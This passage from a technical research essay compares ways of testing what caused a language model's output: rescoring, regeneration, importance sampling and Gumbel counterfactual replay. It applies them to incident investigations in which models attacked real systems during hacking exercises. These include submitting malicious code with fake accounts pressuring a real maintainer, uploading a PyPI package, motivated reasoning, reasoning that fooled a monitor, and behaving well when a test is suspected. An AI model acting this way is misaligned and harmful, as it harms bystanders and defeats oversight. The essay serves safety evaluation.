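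The method is also hard to use on mathematics and code. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that numbers and operators occur in many unrelated problems. Making "24" or a multiplication sign less probable may not remove the calculation being tested, and could disrupt others.

When the answer doesn't change, Tutek and colleagues list three possible reasons. The unlearning may have missed the relevant knowledge, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the stated reasoning may have been unfaithful. Because the result can't distinguish between these, they describe the share of changed answers as a lower bound on faithfulness. But the controls with irrelevant sentences show that many changes don't come from losing the step's content, so the share is not necessarily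 a lower bound.

### Chains that leave out a hint

FUR can give a different result from a hint test on the same reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava found that when a hint changed the answer, about 80% or more of the chains from three smaller models didn't mention the hint, which a hint test counts as unfaithful. They then applied FUR to those chains, keeping the hint in the prompt. They also tried a filler test, which replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes.

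The table shows the results on ARC-Easy when the hint was a professor's opinion.

| Model | Chains without the hint | Usable for FUR | Answer changed by FUR | Answer changed by filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b-it | 1,181 | 711 | 239 (34%) | 531 of 1,181 (45%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 158 | 83 | 54 (65%) | 61 of 158 (39%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 318 | 28 | 25 (89%) | 44 of 78 (56%) |

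Many chains that fail the hint test therefore pass at least one of the others, but the results vary widely. On StrategyQA with the same hint, FUR changed the answer for 47 of 56 usable chains from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but none of 83 from gemma-3-4b-it. The high rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is based on only a small part of its chains, because the model often wrote nothing useful after seeing the hint, and a chain counted only if the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

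Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint, that chance approached 90% for gemma-3-4b-it at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. The smaller models mostly didn't mention hints in metadata or black squares, however many chains they wrote. Someone who reads a single chain would still usually miss the hint.

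A hint test checks whether the model reports a known influence, while FUR checks whether unlearning something the model did report changes its answer, so their results need not conflict. A chain can pass FUR because one of its facts matters and still omit the main reason for the answer. The FUR rates may also be too high here. Zaman and Srivastava report efficacy and specificity but no control with irrelevant sentences, and they selected questions on which a hint had already changed the model's answer. Such answers may be unusually easy to change again.

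### Training on one measure and testing on another

To see what the measures have in common, Sun and colleagues trained three models to do better on one and tested them on the rest. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest score. Their parametric score is the share of steps that change the model's answer when it unlearns them.

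Training on the parametric score improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on a contextual score improved the parametric score in 40 of 48. The gains were often small. On OpenBookQA, training with the filler test raised the parametric score by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training on the parametric score directly. Contextual measures sometimes conflicted with each other. Training models to react to added mistakes made their answers less stable under harmless rewording in 8 of 12 cases.

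These results suggest that the two kinds of measure overlap, but not that either is correct. Sun and colleagues note that there is no gold standard for faithfulness to compare them with. A model's parametric score could also rise because training made the model easier to disturb with any unlearning. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose after training, so the models hadn't become worse at the task, but unlearning irrelevant sentences before and after training would test that possibility more directly.

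## How many samples and which controls does each test need?

On one model, erasing irrelevant sentences produced more than half of FUR's apparent effect. Tests on prompts and written reasoning need controls too, and tests that regenerate the answer also need enough samples to separate an effect from chance. The extra runs take little compute for rescoring but can take a great deal for regenerating.

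### The cost of one experiment

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 reasoning texts averaging about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens each, or roughly 2,900 sentences in all. Changing each sentence once and rescoring the answer takes about 2,900 passes through the model. The total is at most about 12 million tokens, even if the software processes the whole text every time.

At 100 samples per sentence, regenerating takes about 288,000 rollouts. If half of the text remains to be written on average, the model has to generate about 600 million tokens, 50 times as many as rescoring processes. The difference in computing time can be even larger, because a model generates new tokens one after another.

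The figure of 600 million is an upper estimate, because a researcher can stop sampling once the answer has settled. Bogdan and colleagues analysed only the sentences before that point, after which more than 98% of rollouts agree. The estimate already assumes that each set of rollouts is used twice, since rollouts that keep one sentence start from the same text as rollouts that replace the next.

Tests on a prompt take less computation, but they must be repeated for every answer someone wants to check. CREDIT, developed by Zhou and colleagues, requires four extra answers to test one suggestion and eight to test two.

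### What a few samples can miss

Suppose removing an instruction from an agent's prompt raises the probability of a harmful act from 0.1% to 2%. If we regenerate 20 times after the removal, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that no run contains the act, so we would probably miss a 20-fold increase. We would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the act at least once.

Rescoring a fixed text of the act could reveal the change in two passes. If every way of carrying out the act became 20 times as probable, the log-probability of that text would rise by ln 20, or about 3. But we first need such a text, and the original setup produces one only about once in 1,000 runs. We could write one ourselves, but the model might never write it. The log-probability could also rise because the model has become more likely to use that wording, even if the act is as rare as before. Rescoring is therefore a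 sensitive way to look for a change in how often a rare act occurs, but it doesn't measure the new rate.

Small samples can also make a label depend on luck. CREDIT calls a suggestion influential if the model's first answer matches it and at most one of four answers without it does. Suppose the first answer matches, and the model would give that answer 30% of the time without the suggestion. The probability of zero or one match is then

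0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.65

Exactly two matches occur 26% of the time, and the case is then left unscored. Three or four matches occur 8% of the time, and the suggestion is then labeled non-influential. The same model can get any of the three labels on the same question.

More samples help only partly. With 20 answers and the same proportions as cut-offs, the case is almost never labelled non-influential, but it is still labelled influential 42% of the time and left unscored 58%, because its rate of 30% is close to the 25% cut-off. Reporting the estimated rate with its margin of error would be more informative.

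Such borderline cases were uncommon in the CREDIT experiments. Between 1% and 6% of user suggestions were unscored, depending on the model and question set. Zhou and colleagues also simulated drawing the four answers again, and 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same, or about 95% among answers that agreed with the suggestion. The simulation kept the first answer fixed, so it doesn't account for random variation in that answer.

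### From rescored answers to regenerated ones

In principle, we can work out what regenerating would show by rescoring many original answers. Let *f*(R) be 1 if answer R has some feature, such as mentioning the Depression, and 0 if not. The share of new answers with the feature is

Σ P(R | C′) *f*(R) = Σ P(R | C) *w*(R) *f*(R), where *w*(R) = P(R | C′) / P(R | C)

The two sides are equal because P(R | C) cancels. The right side is an average over answers sampled with the original context C, each multiplied by its weight *w*(R), a method called importance sampling. If *d* is the drop in log-probability that rescoring measures, the weight is e^(−*d*), so the calculation needs only the original samples and their two scores.

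In the mill example, "1932, during the Depression" made up 72% of the original answers. Its probability fell from 0.72 to 0.08 without the document, so its weight is 0.08/0.72, or 1/9. Multiplying its 72% share by 1/9 gives 8%, the share we would find by regenerating. As before, we have to score the whole answer, not just the phrase.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if every answer that is possible after the change was also possible before it. Top-p sampling can violate this condition because it gives some tokens zero probability. The probabilities in the weights must also come from the sampling settings that produced the answers.

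An unbiased estimate can still be useless, because it can be far from the true value in every experiment. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.001 when it has the Tokyo document and 0.95 when it doesn't. Each sampled "Paris" then gets a weight of 0.95/0.001, or 950. If we sample 100 answers with the document, there is a 90% chance that none of them is "Paris", and we would estimate its probability without the document as zero. If one is, the estimate is 950/100, or 9.5, which is not a valid probability. The estimates average 0.95 only over many such experiments.

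Long answers have this problem even when the change is slight, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the model chooses between two equally probable tokens at every position, and the intervention changes their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Each ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8, and its square averages (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. If the positions are independent, the squared weight of a text of *T* tokens averages 1.04 to the power *T*, by a derivation in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). That is about 50 for 100 tokens and 6.5 million for 400. The weights always average 1, so a large average square means that a few answers account for nearly all the total weight.

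A common check, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) recommends, is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In the two-token example, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would be only about as informative as 20 new ones.

These papers come from reinforcement learning, where developers often train a model on answers that an earlier version wrote. *VESPO* (2026) describes plain importance sampling as impractical there, because the variance of the weights grows exponentially with length. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested importance sampling in a simulation where the exact weights were known. For medium and large changes, its typical error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5 as the texts lengthened from 25 to 400 tokens. The error of direct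 estimation stayed near 0.01 at every length.

Researchers can limit the largest weights, but this introduces bias. They can also average the log-ratios over the tokens, as some context-attribution studies do with log-probability drops. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that averaging gives short and long answers the same weight when their true weights differ enormously. With an average drop of 0.1 per token, the true weight is 0.37 for an answer of 10 tokens and 0.00005 for one of 100, but averaging gives 0.90 for both.

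If an early part of the answer determines the feature we care about, a safer option is to weight by that part alone. The ratios for the later tokens average 1 regardless of the tokens before them, so leaving them out adds no bias. For example, to estimate how often a model would still open its answer with "1932", we need to weight only by the opening, however long the answer is.

### Regenerating with the same random numbers

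When we compare an old answer with a new one, some of the difference comes from the random choice of tokens. A third design keeps those random choices the same. It relies on a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number *u* to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the token *v* with the largest log *p*(*v*) + *u*(*v*)

Software can choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate token's log-probability and taking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The software can then save the random numbers, change the prompt or the reasoning, and rerun the model with the same numbers.

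Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used this to ask how a story would have continued if its hero were named Captain Maeve instead of Captain Lyra. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few tokens. With the original numbers, the next sentence stayed the same, and Maeve, like Lyra, found an island that granted a single wish. But Lyra's story ends in regret, while Maeve gets her lost love back. Since the random numbers were the same, the name must have caused the difference, though perhaps only by changing one close choice between words, which then changed the rest of the story.

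The same random seed is enough if both runs start at the beginning of the answer. If the second run starts partway through, the software must restore the state of the random number generator for each position, or the two runs will use different random numbers at the same position.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how to draw random numbers that would have led a model to write a given text, for cases where nobody saved the original numbers. The paper uses this method to check knowledge edits for side effects. If an edit had no effect on an unrelated sentence, replaying the numbers would reproduce it exactly. After GPT2-XL was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, or koalas in New Zealand, its continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences differed from the originals by 10% to 15%, measured by the number of character changes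 needed to turn one into the other. With new random numbers, the continuations would have differed even without an edit.

They also replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the new versions, 54.6% named Rome and 45.4% still named Paris. The replayed numbers had helped produce "Paris" in the original sentences, so they made it more likely again. The 45.4% is therefore not the edit's failure rate in ordinary use.

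Replaying the numbers can also save samples. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used the same random numbers for different models taking the same exam. This leaves the expected difference between their scores unchanged, but reduces its variance when the scores tend to rise and fall together:

variance with separate numbers = variance with shared numbers + 2 × covariance of the scores

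In one comparison, sampling with shared random numbers gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75% for very similar models and practically zero for very different ones.

The same algebra applies to one model with and without a passage. Suppose the model gives one of two one-word answers, and the probability of the first is 0.9 with the passage and 0.8 without it. With separate random numbers, the answers differ in 26% of pairs, sometimes in the wrong direction (the first answer appears only without the passage). With shared random numbers, they differ in only 10% of pairs, always in the expected direction, and the variance of the difference falls from 0.25 to 0.09. For answers this short, though, we could read off the two probabilities instead of sampling.

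The design adds an assumption about how the random choice works. Suppose a model gives London a probability of 0.2, Paris 0.2 and Rome 0.6, and an intervention changes these to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One ordinary way to sample is to lay these probabilities end to end, in that order, on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. The point 0.25 falls on Paris before the change and on London after it. The Gumbel method would never switch from Paris to London here, because Paris has not become less probable relative to London. Both methods produce the same probabilities, so ordinary outputs can't show which method correctly describes how this one answer would have changed, however many are collected.

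A researcher who runs the model can choose the sampler, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the Gumbel method by default. The assumption that text from elsewhere was sampled this way is harder to justify. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) replay recovered numbers to write improved versions of students' essays, and they call the Gumbel model a modelling choice rather than a discovered structure.

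Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that the method preserves tokens when we usually care about meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the random numbers makes "2" more likely, although a cautious agent should pick something else. They propose sorting actions by meaning, for instance into cautious and courageous ones, and carrying over the category instead of the token, which requires the researcher to choose the categories.

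### Repeating the run without a change

With ordinary random sampling, the first control is to regenerate the answer with nothing changed, because an answer that changes after we remove a passage might have changed anyway. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of two identical copies of a model. Their answers will differ on some questions, and someone who didn't know they were identical might conclude that one was better.

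Zhou and colleagues included a check of this kind, sampling eight answers with the suggestion and eight without it. For the cases they had labelled influential, the suggestion raised the rate of the suggested answer by 82 percentage points in the untrained model. For the cases labelled non-influential, the average rise was still 7 to 9 points, so "non-influential" doesn't mean the suggestion had no effect.

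The control is especially important for KL divergences, which can't be negative and so don't average out to zero. If we draw two sets of 100 answers from the same distribution, with two equally likely answers, the measured divergence between the sets averages about 0.01, the same as for a real shift from 60% to 53%. With ten possible answers, chance alone gives about 0.09. A researcher can estimate the chance level for a particular case by comparing two sets of unchanged runs, each the same size as those in the test.

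### Replacing text instead of deleting it

Deleting a passage removes its facts, but it also changes the text's length and style. A neutral replacement separates these effects. For example, we could compare the original text, which contains "The mill closed in 1932", with a version that has "The mill stood by the river" instead and a version with the sentence deleted. The difference between the original and neutral versions estimates the effect of the date, and the difference between the neutral and deleted versions estimates the effect of having a sentence there at all. Using several neutral sentences helps because any single one might push the model towards a particular answer.

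CREDIT doesn't include this control, so part of a measured effect could come from the user expressing any opinion at all. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that removal has to leave the task unchanged. This is easy when removing a user's suggestion, but not when removing a system prompt or a tool's output in the middle of an agent's work.

### Deciding whether two answers match

Simple text matching often fails. For example, it would count "Vivaldi wrote it, not Bach" as a match for "Bach". Zhou and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3.8 Flash decide whether answers matched, and checked it against two people who labelled 100 answers without seeing its decisions. The model agreed with one person on 89 answers and with the other on 99. The two people agreed with each other on 88, and the model agreed with them on all 88. Most of the 12 answers they disagreed on were long and either hedged or listed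 several options.

Matching errors can make a suggestion look influential when it isn't, or hide its influence. In one case, a user asked what "keep fallin' on my head" in a Burt Bacharach song and suggested "raindrops". Without the suggestion, the model answered "raindrops" once and "rain" three times. The judge counted only one match, so the suggestion was classed as influential, although the model gave nearly the same answer without it. In another case, the judge treated "coypu" as a match for "Myocastor coypus", so a suggestion that had changed the name the model used was classed as non-influential.

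Software faults can also affect the judge. Zhou and colleagues found that their judge had received only the first 80 characters of about a quarter of the questions. Judging again with the full questions changed 1.1% to 1.5% of the decisions. Unchanged runs help expose a judge that is too strict, because it will report differences there too.

### Reporting the sampling settings

Temperature can change a result even when the model and prompt stay the same. Suppose the suggested answer is a single token with only one competing token, and the model gives it 30% of the time without the suggestion at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, that rate falls to about 20%, and the chance that CREDIT's rule classifies the suggestion as influential rises from 65% to 83%. With greedy decoding, the chance would be 100%, because the model would never give the suggested answer without the suggestion.

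Zhou and colleagues evaluated the open models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, but used each company's default settings for the commercial models. Whether a suggestion counts as influential therefore depends partly on those defaults. Using the defaults is appropriate for describing the products as people use them, but it makes the models themselves harder to compare. A study that reports both rescored and regenerated results should also state whether it used the same temperature and top-p to compute the rescored probabilities and to sample the regenerated answers.

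## Which test supports which claim about safety?

After a model has done something harmful, or before a company releases one, people want to know several different things. Did a particular document or instruction cause the act? Would the model have acted the same way without it? Did its stated motive drive the act? Would someone reading its reasoning have noticed? If developers tried to remove dangerous knowledge, can the model still produce it? The table matches each claim to a test. A null result means the test produced no change or no harmful output.

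| Claim | Most direct test | Dangerous error | Does a null result count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This input caused this output | Remove the input and rescore the whole output | Clearing an input that did cause it | Weakly, because another source may have filled the gap |
| The model would have acted the same without it | Remove the input, regenerate many times and sort the acts by kind | Thinking the problem is solved once one trigger is gone | Yes, if the model evidently took in the change |
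| The stated motive drove the act | Change the motive, or the evidence for it, and regenerate | Accepting an excuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Reading the reasoning is informative | Compare what a monitor catches with and without the reasoning | Relying on a monitor that the reasoning misleads | Only if the monitor catches known cases |
| The model can no longer produce this content | Regenerate many answers to varied questions | Releasing a model that still can | Weakly, and only after a determined search |

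### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises. The model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

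Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they weren't real. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks like this one, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, first replacing misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet.

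The researchers tested the model with nine different numbers of clarifications, from zero to 16. They ran it 25 times with each, for a total of 225 runs of up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the responses from websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked the tested model questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run when the summary contained all 16 clarifications, although with about four it usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, the model attacked in three of 25 runs. Ten models continued the attack in 42% of 2,250 runs without that section, counting preparation for a further harmful step as continuing.

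Anthropic had published similar reruns in September 2026, after an earlier incident. Mythos 5 was working on another hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The researchers reran five turns from two points in the record: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They changed what the model had just seen so that its surroundings looked more real or more fake. At action 67, signs of a real system made the model more likely to write that its target might be real (about 88% of runs, up from 11%). But it went on to act outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs in either case.

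### Did this input cause this act?

All these reruns regenerate the model's behaviour, so they show how often an input leads to a kind of act, but not necessarily whether it caused the act on the occasion in question.

In another of Anthropic's cases, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system during an exercise, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when the record contained a fictitious company name instead, so the real name probably caused it to stop in the original run. But someone who saw only that run might wrongly conclude that the model usually stops when it recognises a real company.

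Rescoring could mislead us here, although it is appealing for an act this rare because we would only need to score the original decision to stop, once with the real company name in the record and once with the fictitious one. If the decision mentions the company, its text will become less probable when the name is removed from the record, whether or not the model is still inclined to stop. To avoid this, we would have to change the name in the scored text too, and we would then be scoring text the model never wrote.

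A null result is weak evidence that an input played no part. The AISI reruns with neutral wording show that Mythos 5 didn't need words like "persona" in its summary to continue the attack. They can't rule out that those words helped it form the plan earlier, because the edited summary still described its work on the attack. Once the plan is in the record, removing its original cause may change nothing, as with the duplicate document in the mill example.

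Removing a planted instruction usually produces a large drop, as in the tests with prompt injections. Investigators should look closely at any input whose removal produces a large drop, but they shouldn't rule out an input because the drop is small.

### Would the model have acted the same way without it?

Here the finding is a null result, which can be strong evidence. If the true attack rate with 16 clarifications were below 89%, the chance of seeing 25 attacks in 25 runs would be less than 5%. We also know that the clarifications affected the model, because they changed its answers to direct questions. Without that check, we couldn't rule out that the model had overlooked them.

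The result still applies only to the information that the researchers changed. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. The table shows how often Anthropic found that the model accessed or attacked the company's system in reruns from that incident.

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system | Total |
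|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Note from the user prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model already treated the company as real, so further proof from the registration record made almost no difference. It also treated the company as part of the exercise, and evidence against this did change its behaviour. A researcher who had tested only the registration record might have concluded that no information would stop the model.

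The timing of the information matters too. Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work came in between. Timing may help explain why the two investigations appear to conflict. In the PyPI reruns, a single line stating that the host was on the public internet always stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, whereas in the AISI reruns, 16 clarifications did not stop the model. Anthropic's line was in the latest output, while AISI's clarifications were in a summary of past work, so they may have influenced the model less. The two tasks also differed, and neither investigation tested this explanation.

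Järviniemi and colleagues describe their edits as simulating a model that had learned the facts earlier in the task. The reruns show that Mythos 5 would continue an attack it had already prepared, but they are weaker evidence that it would have started one, because a model that had known from the start that the maintainer was a real bystander might never have planned the attack.

Replacing the record with a summary can also affect the model. During the PyPI incident, the share of Mythos 5's answers that acknowledged a real-world impact fell almost to zero, then rose to about 40% after the software summarised the record a second time. A model restarted from a summary may be in a different state from the one that did the harm.

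Rerunning a whole incident would avoid these problems, but Anthropic's runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so researchers also build shorter simulated tasks. These can give quite different results from a replay. When Opus 5 took over at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI upload, it declined to proceed every time. In a new set of simulated exercises whose only solution was out of bounds, Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The exercises gave Opus 5 many more chances to act, and the model running them was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Even so, the replay tested only a single turn that followed another model's work, so Opus 5's refusals there would have been a poor basis for calling it safe.

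### Did the stated belief drive the act?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, after the PyPI reruns had undermined this explanation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. If the model attacks about as often when it writes that the target may be real, then its statement that everything is simulated can't contribute much to the attack. The same reasoning applied to the sentences about self-preservation in the blackmail experiments, since removing them also had little effect.

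The belief may still have mattered in another way. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when a line in the record made it clear that the target was real, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. It may have been willing to attack as long as it could find some reason to think the target was fake. In that case, making it less confident of this would change its behavior much less than making it certain that the target was real.

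Both investigations also found that the model's reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, but many human programmers have such a file to give instructions to an AI coding assistant. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". This is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't settle what caused the attack, since people and models can act on beliefs they hold for bad reasons.

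A researcher can test a belief more directly by writing it into the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Anthropic did this with the research model that had stopped when it recognised a real company. The table shows how often the model stopped within ten turns.

| Sentence at the start of the model's reasoning | Stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| The environment is simulated | 0% |
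| The environment is real | 100% |

Inserting the neutral control sentence seems to have made the model somewhat more likely to stop, so the statement about reality should be compared with 14%, not 5.5%. The difference is still very large, and it shows that writing this belief into the reasoning is enough to stop the model. It doesn't show that the model would normally reach that belief, or that the lack of it explains the original attack. The inserted statement is also an off-policy edit, and the model may have treated something so blunt almost as an instruction.

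Two related beliefs make it hard to judge whether newer models are safer. A model may believe that its surroundings are simulated, which can make a harmful act seem acceptable, so the test could overstate the danger in real use. Or it may believe that someone is testing its behaviour, which can make it more careful, so the test could understate the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning that the exercise was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious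 Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

Comparing models can't resolve this, because the newer ones differ in both training and suspicion. A better test would be to take runs in which a newer model suspects a test and declines to attack, change its belief that it is being tested, and regenerate what follows. If the model still declined, its good behaviour would probably not depend on the suspicion. Researchers would need to check that the belief had changed, and the model's written reasoning isn't enough to show that. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 what the exercise was for, it said the exercise was a test of alignment 45% of the time, though it had rarely mentioned one unprompted. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the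 question, but the model could also have suspected a test without writing it down.

Asking the model is not a reliable check either. In the September reruns, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked an ordinary question and 27% when told its answer would stay private. In the AISI reruns, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the researchers found a clear gap between what three of them said and did.

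### Would reading the reasoning have revealed it?

Forced answers and regenerated steps can show whether a model needs its written reasoning to carry out a harmful act. People often argue that if it does, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch the act. But these tests don't show whether the reasoning would alert a reader, because a model may need a chain of thought that presents a harmful act as harmless. It may also describe the act candidly in reasoning it doesn't need.

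Anthropic tested the second part of the argument on the incidents. It kept the record of the model's actions fixed and ran a language-model monitor on it with and without the reasoning. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident with the reasoning and about 50% without it. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed.

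The research model's incident showed the opposite pattern. The monitor flagged it only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm, and flagged nothing when given just the messages, the actions and their results. A monitor given only the reasoning or only the actions would therefore have missed one of the two incidents. Running the monitor both ways and investigating any alarm would have caught both, but with more false alarms.

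This experiment tests how useful the reasoning is to one monitor with one set of instructions. A monitor that ignored any claim about simulation might have done better on the PyPI incident with the reasoning than without it. Models also differ in how often their reasoning contains anything to find. In the AISI reruns, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A monitor that looked only for such passages would miss the other attacks, so the lack of an alert would be poor evidence that nothing was wrong.

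### When does finding nothing count?

A claim that a model can no longer produce something depends on a null result, meaning that the test fails to find it. If the old answer is still probable when rescored, the model has clearly not lost it, but a low probability may mean only that the model now words the answer differently. Regenerating the answer is a better test of this claim, provided that researchers sample many times, as leak@k does, and ask in many ways.

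The same caution applies to harmful acts. In the 100 hacking scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs, and neither did Claude Opus 5.5 in 300. If the runs were independent, the true rates would probably be below 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Opus 5.5. But in its reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is more reassuring, although it may have given those reasons because it suspected a test.

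Sometimes a run ends before a model has had enough time to act. Claude Opus 4.8 delivered malicious code in 8% of runs, but 153 of its 200 runs ended early because it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate could have been higher in longer tests.

A null result is stronger evidence when the same test has found the behaviour in a model known to have it. Anthropic built a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. None of eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The researchers made the attack easy so that lack of skill couldn't explain why a model didn't attack. The results are reasonable evidence that the production models were unwilling to attack in this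 scenario, but not that they would refuse in others.

Tests for sabotage show why that last step is difficult. AISI reports that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but says this result can't rule out different behaviour when a model doesn't suspect a test. In the same tests, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, so a model that doesn't start sabotage may still continue it. AISI also notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. More samples of the same scenario would not reveal such a model, because it would decline every time.

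### What rescoring could add

Anthropic's September assessment lists four methods: reading the model's reasoning, asking it questions, examining its internal states and regenerating from edited records. Rescoring isn't among them, but it has advantages for investigating an incident. It measures the probability of the exact text that did the harm, so nobody has to decide whether a new act is similar enough to the old one. It also takes far less computing time than rerunning hours of work. An investigator could remove each of hundreds of passages from the record in turn and measure how much less probable the harmful command becomes.

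Rescoring is most useful for rare acts, which may never occur in a few hundred reruns. Mythos 5.1, for example, delivered malicious code once in 300 runs of the hacking scenarios, but scoring the text of that delivery with and without a new instruction would take two passes. In an agent's record, we would score only the tokens the model wrote and leave the tool results unchanged.

Rescoring the original command measures only one way of doing harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model about to attack writes that command 2% of the time and takes some other harmful action 43% of the time. After we add a warning that names the command, the command falls to 0.2% and other harmful actions rise to 44.8%. The model still does harm 45% of the time, but rescoring shows a drop of 2.3 nats, which could be mistaken for a success. Real models do switch actions in this way. When Anthropic simulated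 a safeguard that blocked Mythos 5's actions, the model often tried similar actions to get around the block.

Conversely, rescoring can show no effect from a warning that prevents most of the harm. For example, the warning might leave the probability of the original command at 2% but reduce the combined probability of all other harmful actions from 43% to 5%.

If we change the evidence about the target but keep the reasoning the model wrote just before the command, including "this is a simulation", the command will probably stay likely. This test measures the direct effect of the evidence. Letting the model reason again measures the total effect, which is what matters for whether a warning would work. Investigators can compare the two results to estimate how much the stated belief contributes.

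An investigation needs both tests when it has to explain one harmful act and also prevent others like it. Rescoring can narrow a long record down to a few passages that seem to matter. Regenerating from the record without those passages then shows whether the model stops, does harm in another way, or does the same thing in different words. Even a large drop in the probability of one known harmful text is not enough to justify releasing a model, because users will see whatever the model writes instead.
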